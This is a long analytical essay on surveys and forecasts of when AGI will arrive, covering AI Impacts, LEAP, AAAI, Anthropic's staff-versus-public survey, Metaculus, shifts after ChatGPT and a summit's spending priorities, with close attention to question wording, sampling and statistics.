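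AI Impacts' *FAQ* accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but argues that too few did so to matter much. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and all participants could receive $50. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90% and everyone else averaged 50%, they would raise the overall average by only about four percentage points.

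Another known bias works in the opposite direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI sooner. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Nobody knows what most of the 85% who didn't respond think, but the biases that AI Impacts could measure seem small compared with the effects of wording.

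### What experts and superforecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent evidence from its regular panel of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about AGI as it defines the term: affordable AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation. (A footnote to the results describes a stricter standard, beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

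The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

Reports of this survey often give 2050 as the experts' date for AGI, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Multiplying by 80% puts it back:

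| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if it rises linearly between those dates. This is approximate, because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions and the median respondent may differ between them. But the experts' overall median must be later than 2050 unless the two sets of answers are related in some very unusual way.

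The question is also about when people will agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it arrives. People already disagree about whether AGI is here, so convincing half the panel might take years. A panellist who expects the technology in 2042 could reasonably answer 2046.

Despite these late medians, LEAP's experts think enormous change could come soon. They also forecast how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier developments, giving on average a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Someone who expects AGI in the 2050s may therefore still see about a one-in-three chance that AI will be among the most important developments in history by 2040.

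### When a share of votes became a probability

An institute that specialises in forecasting misreported its own results from an earlier LEAP question. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The institute asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute reported this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

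A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. In the LEAP question, one panellist might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. If the second panellist averages the two outcomes, both will answer 23%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance.

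Critics on the EA Forum pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, titotal seems to have played an important part. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI doesn't have this flaw, because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree.

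The critics also objected that the slow scenario was too fast. It included AI that could do about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs and household robots that could load a dishwasher, and panellists had no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered slower progress. That is a fair reading of the question, but calling such a world "slow" could still raise people's expectations of AI. AI has since improved so quickly at software work that this part of the scenario no longer looks demanding.

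### A question about scaling that has no date

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked AI researchers a different question for its 2025 panel on the future of the field. As mentioned earlier, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, a result sceptics often cite.

The AAAI's question was about how AGI might be reached, not when. A researcher could think that AGI needs one more breakthrough and still expect AGI within five years, since thousands of talented people are looking for that breakthrough and AI increasingly helps them. Another could think that scaling will work but that paying for enough computing power will take until 2050. Judging by their answers to the AAAI's question, the first researcher would seem to expect AGI later than the second.

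The result counts against the simplest argument for early AGI, that companies need only build larger versions of what they have, but less against the argument that AI will speed up the search for better methods. The meaning of "current approaches" is also unclear, because developers keep adding new kinds of training, which respondents could regard as part of the current approach or as a departure from it.

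### The public and the staff of an AI company

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and the US public mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but expected very different things by 2030. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), gives further results and details of the method.

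| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | over 50% |

The figures for working time and for respondents' own work cover only adults with jobs. Many people at Anthropic write software or do AI research, which are among the jobs AI does best, so they could expect AI to take over more of their own work even if they agreed with the public about every other occupation. The gap was even larger on the question about a Nobel-level discovery, which does not depend on what job the respondent has.

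The samples also differ. The 10,980 US adults came from an opt-in online panel, and the polling company weighted their answers to match the population. The 1,334 staff came from every department, and their answers were unweighted. US adults could answer "don't know", and the analysis left out the 12% to 21% who did so on each question. If it had counted them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the public's figure would have been between 31% and 34%. That would widen the gap slightly, so leaving them out can't have caused it.

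Sacher and colleagues found that, among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The relationship was about equally strong in both groups. They conclude that staff and the public have had different experiences of AI, but don't seem to have different theories of the labour market. Staff report larger benefits. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less.

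Experience is a plausible explanation, but the survey can't distinguish it from selection. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and those who become disillusioned may leave. Staff may also own shares whose value depends on their being right. A better test would be to follow new employees and see whether their expectations rise after they start work.

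The public's expectations look high or low depending on the question. Anthropic's economists fed each person's survey answers about capability, adoption and time saved into a model of the economy. The median US adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, which would be extraordinary for the United States, and the median for staff was 17.1%. Respondents didn't necessarily expect such growth themselves. In LEAP's 2026 survey, by contrast, the public gave a median of 2037 for AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours, later than experts (2030) and superforecasters (2028).

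Four in ten people in one survey expected Nobel-level discoveries from AI by 2030, while half of the public in another doubted that AI would be reliable at a day's programming before 2037. This combination is odd, although the surveys had different samples and the answers don't strictly contradict one another. Most people have little reason to keep their AI forecasts consistent, and they may find "a Nobel-level discovery" easier to imagine than a score on a software test.

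### How much of the gap is real

The main surveys asked about quite different things:

| Group | When | What AI must be able to do | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| EA Forum users | Late 2025 | The intellectual tasks of human experts | 2035 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
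| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The leaders supplied dates for given probabilities, and their 2033 forecast is seven years earlier than the average of 2040 from researchers who did the same. The familiar gap of about 15 years comes from comparing 2033 with the researchers' 2047. The researchers also answered more than two years earlier, before much of the progress that has since surprised forecasters, and "every task" is a stricter standard than 90% of roles. These differences could easily account for the seven-year gap.

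The same surveys can also produce a larger gap. The leaders were asked about roles, which sounds more like "occupations" than "tasks", and their date is 83 years earlier than the researchers' 2116 date for occupations. This comparison is unfair, since the last tenth of occupations might take far longer to automate than the rest, but the usual comparison isn't obviously fairer. The 2023 survey therefore can't show that AI researchers and AI safety leaders disagree by any particular number of years.

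The comparison with LEAP is better because the two surveys took place within three months of each other and both asked for dates. LEAP's definition excludes physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person, which should make its date earlier. But it also includes every non-physical occupation, requires AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals and requires most of the panel to agree, all of which should make its date later.

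With the 20% chance of no agreement included, the median for LEAP's experts is about 2057, some 25 years later than the AI safety leaders' median. If the stricter parts of LEAP's definition added ten years overall, and a broader sample of leaders would have given a median five years later, a gap of about ten years would remain. Both allowances are guesses, but ten years for the definition seems generous, since other parts of it make it easier to meet.

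Some of that remaining gap probably comes from who chooses to work on AI safety. That part would be a real difference in belief and would appear even in a survey of everyone in the field, but it would not be a sign that the community has better evidence.

The groups may disagree most about whether AI will rapidly speed up its own development, which is central to most arguments for AGI this decade. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 299 researchers about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it was unlikely to be, and the rest thought the chances were about even. AI did little AI research at the time, and some of the researchers may have changed their minds since.

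### Technical knowledge or a forecasting record

If these differences are partly real, planners have to decide whether to put more trust in AI researchers, who know the technology, or in superforecasters, who have a record on short-range questions. One reason to doubt the researchers is that their dates in the 2023 survey moved by decades when the question changed from tasks to occupations, which shouldn't happen if their beliefs were well formed.

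Both groups have recently underestimated AI. AI Impacts has now published the results of another wave of its survey, run in December 2024. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, even though he had already argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

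Todd reviewed forecasts of the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd took part in LEAP himself and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most other panellists predicted a lower score, but in September it was 94%.

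The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but came closer than either group. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. If the same rule held for longer forecasts, "AGI in three years" would mean AGI in three to nine years. There is no good reason to assume it does, and company leaders have obvious financial reasons to predict rapid progress.

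This record deserves some weight, but less than it would if the errors were independent. Mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue all rose faster than expected partly because overall AI progress sped up after 2024. Anyone who expected the older, slower trend to return was bound to be wrong about all three, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to several separate ones. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AGI as these surveys define it lies between a test score and an economic effect, since it requires AI to be able to do whole jobs well but doesn't require employers to use it.

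For predicting AI capabilities a year or two ahead, technical knowledge seems to have been more useful than a general forecasting record. Superforecasters may already have adjusted, since by spring 2026 they expected reliable eight-hour software work to arrive two years earlier than the experts did. For AGI itself, choosing between experts and superforecasters makes little difference. The two groups' median dates in LEAP were only three years apart, while AI researchers gave dates 17 years apart depending on whether they were asked for a year or a probability.

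## Whether ChatGPT and later systems changed these beliefs

Many people's expected dates for AGI moved earlier around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release probably caused part of the shift, but a good deal of it came earlier in 2022 or before, especially in and near EA. Most surveys from before and after the release had different respondents, which makes it hard to be more precise. Beliefs have since moved in both directions. Two of the best-known forecasters pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026, partly because they had changed their models.

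### What would show a change of mind

The clearest evidence would come from asking the same people the same question shortly before and shortly after November 2022. If two surveys reach different people, the median answer can change even when nobody has changed their mind. For example, if 40 of 100 respondents expect AGI in 2040 and 60 expect it in 2070, the median is 2070. If the next survey happens to reach 60 people who expect it in 2040 and 40 who expect it in 2070, the median falls to 2040.

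Even when a survey returns to the same people, a change in their answers is hard to interpret without knowing how much those answers drift in ordinary years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) provides a baseline from before ChatGPT. In 2019 the team wrote again to all 352 AI researchers who had answered the 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, and compared 49 people's answers to the same question. The group's combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the shift was not statistically significant. A larger sample of researchers gave 2060 in 2019, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for 2016, though the newer question set a slightly easier standard.

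Over the same three years, researchers' forecast for when AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. They can therefore see impressive progress in one ability without changing their forecast for when AI will be able to do everything.

A 2022 forecasting tournament and its follow-up survey happen to be the closest thing to a before-and-after test of ChatGPT's effect on these beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute let the tournament's 80 superforecasters and 89 experts revise their forecasts until 31 October, then sent them the survey between November and February. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports the answers to one question asked in both, which was how likely the world economy is to grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Growth that fast is a common definition of transformative AI.

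| Median answer | Tournament, to October 2022 | Follow-up, November 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| Experts in the field | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

ChatGPT didn't cause a large rise in estimates. The drop among experts means little, because it compares a few people with a much larger group. Some people may also have answered the follow-up before ChatGPT came out. The question is a poor test of timelines anyway, because someone who moves their date for AGI from 2060 to 2045 has little reason to change a forecast for the whole century.

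Superforecasters in the same tournament gave AGI a lower probability after ChatGPT because the definition had changed, not because they had become more sceptical. Before ChatGPT, the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the follow-up, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, which is a much stricter test than Bostrom's affirmation.

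### Thirteen years earlier in fifteen months

The largest surveys on either side of ChatGPT are those of AI Impacts, which questioned AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares them with the 2016 survey:

| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
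| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The expected date for HLMI moved by one year in the six years before ChatGPT, then by 13 years in about 15 months. The expected date for full automation fell by 48 years, but 28 of those years reversed a rise between 2016 and 2022, so it is only 20 years earlier than it was in 2016.

Grace and colleagues tested both falls among respondents who supplied dates for given probabilities, and both were statistically significant (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.0052 for full automation). The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions, so the added venues don't explain the falls. Asking for dates instead of probabilities shifts the answer by more than 13 years, but AI Impacts asked both ways each time, so wording can't explain the falls either.

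The samples still consist largely of different people. Scott Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. The publicity around ChatGPT could have changed which researchers replied in 2023. But that would explain the whole fall only if the new respondents were very different from the old ones, and the biases that AI Impacts measured in 2023 were small.

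Alexander also says that forecasters often give a wait that sounds reasonable, such as 30 years, whatever year it is, so their dates move later as time passes. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' dates for specific milestones moved later by a median of three years. This habit makes the fall in 2023 more striking. Repeating their 2022 wait for HLMI of about 37 years would have given a date around 2061, but the researchers cut the wait to 24 years.

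ChatGPT gave researchers good reason to expect AI milestones sooner. In 2022 they had put five of the survey's milestones between four and ten years away, and ChatGPT met all five within four months, according to the judges Alexander cites. The changes in their forecasts between 2022 and 2023 are also consistent with ChatGPT's influence. When tasks are ranked by how far their dates fell, those near the top include writing a bestselling novel, translating a newly discovered language and writing simple Python code. Folding laundry, assembling LEGO and playing StarCraft, which a chatbot does nothing to advance, are at the bottom. The high-school history essay is an exception, because its date barely moved earlier, if at all, although ChatGPT could already write a good one.

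But a lot more than ChatGPT happened in those 15 months. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4, thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. A researcher whose estimate moved from 2060 to 2047 could have been responding to any of these, and the surveys can't separate their effects from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT also made some of these events more likely, so its indirect effect may be larger than its direct one.

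In both 2022 and 2023, the median researcher thought the argument that AI could rapidly speed up its own development had about an even chance of being broadly correct. Researchers therefore seem to have moved their expected dates for AGI earlier without becoming more convinced of this argument, which is a central part of the case for early AGI.

### The alarm before ChatGPT

Some people in and near EA were already alarmed before ChatGPT. In April 2022 Google published PaLM, a large language model, and other researchers showed language models directing robots. Within days, a post called *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. It urged EA to switch collectively to campaigning among AI experts for limits on computing power.

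Readers objected that the post contained no workable plan, and that a botched alarm could lead to hasty bans. One reader strongly disagreed that AGI had even a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. On 10 April the author withdrew the call, describing the post as "rash and ill-conceived", but stood by its probabilities for AGI arriving soon.

Three years later, a commenter on the retracted post wrote that it had been right and its critics wrong. The commenter said ChatGPT came out a month after the retraction, but it was nearly eight months.

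Metaculus recorded a similar early shift among a much larger group. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the community's median date for AGI fell from mid-2057 in 2022 to October 2031 in 2023. Hadshar gives the median on 31 October 2022 as 2040, so about two-thirds of that 26-year fall happened before ChatGPT was released.

Forecasts on Metaculus's question about "weak" AGI, which sets an easier test, followed the same pattern. One team in the forecasting tournament noted that the question's median had already moved six years closer during 2022. The median was 2028 at the end of October, and Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, reported that by late March 2023 it was just over two years away. It therefore moved closer by nearly three more years in the months around ChatGPT's release.

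Metaculus has the same weakness as the AI Impacts surveys, since anyone can join or stop forecasting. News about AI probably drew new forecasters, who may have expected AGI sooner than the existing ones did. For the AI safety community, the 2030 median from LessWrong's 2023 survey can't show a change by itself, because the survey took place after ChatGPT's release.

### What ChatGPT taught one sceptic

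Public changes of mind are weak evidence about a whole group, but unlike medians, they can include reasons. In April 2022, days after the fire-alarm post, Matthew Barnett offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. That December, he wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that his views had changed substantially. His median for transformative AI was now about 2047, and his most likely year was around 2035. He defined transformative AI as world economic growth above 30% a year or something equally significant. He conceded the bet in 2023, before it was due.

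Barnett gave six reasons, and ChatGPT featured in only one. He had thought it would be hard to get language models to reason reliably through many steps, and using them, ChatGPT included, had persuaded him otherwise. His other reasons were:

- He had built a forecasting model, and its median was 2037.
- He had thought more about AI speeding up AI research.
- He had underestimated the gains from scaling and how fast companies might increase their spending.
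- Almost everyone else seemed to be moving to earlier dates.
- He now expected regulation to delay AI by three to ten years instead of 20.

The last reason alone, which is unrelated to AI's capabilities, could have moved his date by ten years or more. Barnett would have weakly bet on transformative AI arriving before 2039 if nothing went badly wrong and nobody deliberately slowed it down. Someone who compared his 2047 date with another forecast that ignored regulation might therefore see a disagreement about technology where there was none.

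Still, he said in the comments that ChatGPT had changed his mind more than almost any other language model. He did not think it had major new abilities, but it showed him that he had been bad at prompting GPT-3, whose dialogue he had found surprisingly incoherent. One commenter was puzzled that so many people saw ChatGPT as progress, since skilled users could already get similar results. Another, whose median estimate was between 2032 and 2042, became more worried about the risk but didn't change that estimate.

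People who had followed language models closely therefore had less to learn from ChatGPT than people who hadn't. This would explain why Metaculus forecasts shifted mostly before its release and those of AI researchers in general mostly after. Many of those researchers work on other parts of AI and may not have been following language models closely. In 2022 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Their median answer was 2027, although, as Alexander points out, a program had beaten a champion in 2019.

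Barnett's remark about everyone else moving raises a different problem. If people are also reacting to one another, one impressive product can shift the whole group's views repeatedly. Barnett tried to allow for this bandwagon effect and still thought a substantial change was right. *Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong said whose judgement they relied on for timelines. They most often named themselves. This is somewhat reassuring, but people may not notice how much their friends influence their views, and the respondents were self-selected.

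### Priorities and support for regulation

Effective altruists have given AI risk a steadily higher priority, but the trend began before ChatGPT. In the EA Survey, ratings of AI risk kept rising from 2019 to 2022, when AI risk and global poverty were already the two highest-rated causes. The rating for AI risk had risen again by 2024, when the two causes tied for the highest rating. That year, 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty.

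In a supplementary survey at the end of 2023, roughly 600 people said how they would divide EA's resources. On average they gave 23% to AI risk and 30% to global health and development. The question was new, so the answers don't show whether support had risen or fallen since 2022.

Who answers the EA Survey has also changed. About 3,000 people rated causes in 2022 and about 1,850 in 2024. EA lost one of its largest sources of money and much of its reputation when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Highly engaged members rate AI risk above global poverty, while less engaged members rate global poverty higher. If less engaged members were more likely to leave after the scandal, the average rating of AI risk would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind.

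Priority ratings don't measure when people expect AGI either, though 2024 data suggest the two may be connected. After 2022, members gave AI risk a higher priority but agreed slightly less that the very long-term future matters most. A growing belief that AI endangers people alive today could explain both changes. But agreement fell by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and people who rated AI risk highly still wanted to give more to longtermist causes than others did.

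Opinion moved faster among US local officials. In a repeated survey, their support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. ChatGPT may well have caused the rise, but an official can want regulation because of misinformation, privacy or lost jobs without having any view about AGI.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have two of the longest public records of individual timelines. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in spring 2026.

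| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave by 2040, and his 2030 was for a "point of no return", which might come before AGI. Even so, his date fell by about 40 years before ChatGPT and by only two in the month after it came out. By July 2022, Lifland had moved his date ten years earlier because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. His 12-year fall between then and January 2024 is the one that ChatGPT might explain, but he doesn't remember exactly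 why he moved, and the example he gives is GPT-4. He thinks he then moved from 2038 to 2035 partly because he spent a lot of time around people with earlier dates.

Rob Wiblin (2026) describes a wider swing in 2025. Early in the year, OpenAI's first reasoning models convinced much of the AI world that AGI was close, but in the second half people's forecasts moved to later dates than they had given before those models. Kokotajlo fits this pattern only loosely, since he had already pushed his forecast back in February. An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work had convinced him, though he suspected that an apparent slowdown in pretraining had made him receptive to it.

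Lifland moved his forecast date four years later between April and November 2025, and much of that change came from his own models. He added two years in July, after corrections to the *AI 2027* model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and two more in November because of early results from the replacement model. Correcting a faulty model is a good reason to change a forecast, but such a change reflects flaws in the old forecast more than developments in AI that year.

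Several newspapers, including the *Guardian*, made the shift look larger than it was by comparing the most likely year for AGI in *AI 2027* with a later median forecast. Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 when the scenario came out, so by January 2026 it had moved by two to three years. Neither author had ever been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

The move back to earlier dates in early 2026 was based more on new evidence. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizons, and METR had improved its measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered the length of the tasks an Automated Coder would need to complete, from three years of a person's work to one. That difference is about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace.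 His median for the Automated Coder moved by about 18 months, so roughly a third of the change came from lowering this requirement.

By August the forecasting question had also changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group had not been clear about this before, and some members already assumed it. The new wording should make the other members' forecasts earlier, even without new evidence.

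The Metaculus crowd's forecast has changed much less since the large shifts of 2022 and early 2023. In February 2026, its median date for AGI was April 2033, according to a copy of the page kept by the Longterm Wiki. That is 18 months later than the 2023 figure, but nearly three years had passed, so the expected wait was slightly shorter.

### The same people, nine months apart

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked the same people the same question twice, which nobody did properly for ChatGPT. Between June and August 2025, and again in April and May 2026, members of its LEAP panel forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used the statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. A total of 264 experts and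 superforecasters answered both times.

| Average expected level | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The level that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest rose from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century in 2026. But about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

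Because the same people answered, a change in the panel's membership can't explain the rise. AI programming tools also spread quickly during this period, which gave people an obvious reason to expect more from AI. But the question is about AI's impact by 2040 and doesn't mention AGI, so a panellist who saw businesses adopt existing tools faster than expected could raise the forecast without changing their expected date for AGI.

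## Whether people who expect AGI sooner want different policies

People who expect AGI sooner may want somewhat different work on AI risk, but the evidence from within EA is thin. At the 2026 summit, attendees who expected AGI earlier were more supportive of increased spending on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend). Surveys of AI experts and EA Forum users can't test the link properly, because they either combined timing and priorities in one question or didn't match each person's answers on the two. Telling Americans that AI would arrive sooner did not raise their support for policies to deal with job losses. A detailed study of economists and AI experts found that they disagreed about the economy mainly because they expected advanced AI to have different effects, and hardly at all because they expected AI to advance at different speeds.

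### Spending priorities at the summit

The summit's organisers asked the 59 respondents whether the community working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each of several problems than it does now. Answers ranged from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average for misaligned AI takeover was −0.14, slightly in favour of doing less, which surprised the organisers. They then grouped respondents by the year each chose for a 50% chance of AGI. Those who chose 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources, while those who chose a later year leaned substantially towards fewer. The later group accounted for almost all of the negative average.

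Many people in the later group were not sceptical about near-term AGI. The median date was 2033, and 43 of the 59 people gave 2035 or earlier, so nearly half of the later group, if not more, still thought AGI likely within ten years. The comparison is therefore partly between people who expect AGI very soon and people who expect it fairly soon.

Chance could also produce a sizeable gap between two groups of about 30. If individual answers typically differed from their group's average by about one point, two groups with no underlying difference in views would still have averages more than half a point apart about one time in twenty. Even a real gap might not be caused by the dates people expect, because attendees who work together may have picked up both an early date and a concern about misalignment from the same colleagues.

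A vote for fewer resources doesn't mean the voter thinks the risk is small. One respondent rated the problems mainly by how neglected they seemed. A critic on the EA Forum suspected that people had read the question differently, with some voting for growth everywhere and others assuming a fixed budget, where any increase requires a cut elsewhere. Someone who assumed a fixed budget and wanted to help neglected areas might well have voted to cut resources for work on misaligned AI takeover because it was already a central concern of the field.

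Expected dates also had only a weak relationship with how much risk people saw. The correlation of −0.25 mentioned earlier accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. To see how uncertain this is, statisticians convert the correlation r to a scale on which sampling error is roughly symmetrical, and then convert back:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = −0.255

standard error = 1 / √(59 − 3) = 0.134

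95% interval for z = −0.255 ± 1.96 × 0.134 = −0.517 to 0.007

95% interval for r = −0.48 to 0.01

The survey is therefore compatible with no relationship, or with one in which dates account for nearly a quarter of the variation in risk estimates. Under the measured relationship, someone whose date was one standard deviation (perhaps four years) earlier than average would put the risk about six percentage points higher. That difference is small compared with the range of respondents' risk estimates, which ran from 5% to 95%.

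The calculation treats the 59 people as a random sample, which they weren't. They were also similar to one another, which could hide a stronger relationship in EA as a whole. Half of their AGI dates fell within a five-year span, and all of them had come to a meeting about existential risk. A survey that included people who expect AGI in 2070 and rarely think about extinction might find a much higher correlation.

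Attendees agreed more about some other priorities. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to make a dictatorship permanent, and the average answer was +0.78. Some of the summit's most popular memos had argued for this. The average was +0.51 for work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-term future go well, not just to avoid disaster.

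The organisers also asked which areas of work most needed significantly more resources, allowing up to three choices. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15%. The organisers broke down answers by timeline only for misaligned AI, so their published results don't show whether people who expect AGI sooner and those who expect it later also disagreed about human takeover, advocacy or policy.

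These questions concern how a small community should divide its own efforts, not what governments should do. Slowing AI down was not among the options, though one respondent would have added it as a separate category and given it "much more".

### AI experts who think AGI is too far away to worry about

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how strongly they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". The average answers show how far safety researchers differed from the rest:

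| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

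The averages for safety researchers probably come from only seven people. Field puts the group at 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people out of 111, but the average of ten whole numbers can't be 1.86. All nine averages that Field gives for the group fit a whole number divided by seven (1.86 is 13 divided by 7). Most of the safety researchers had also taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, which funded the survey. The gap between 1.86 and 3.18 is large enough to suggest a real difference, but the group is too small and too concentrated in one programme to represent safety researchers in general.

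Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded. Field suspects that experts already interested in AI safety were more likely to take part. If so, the share of all AI experts who think AGI is too far away to worry about is higher than 42%.

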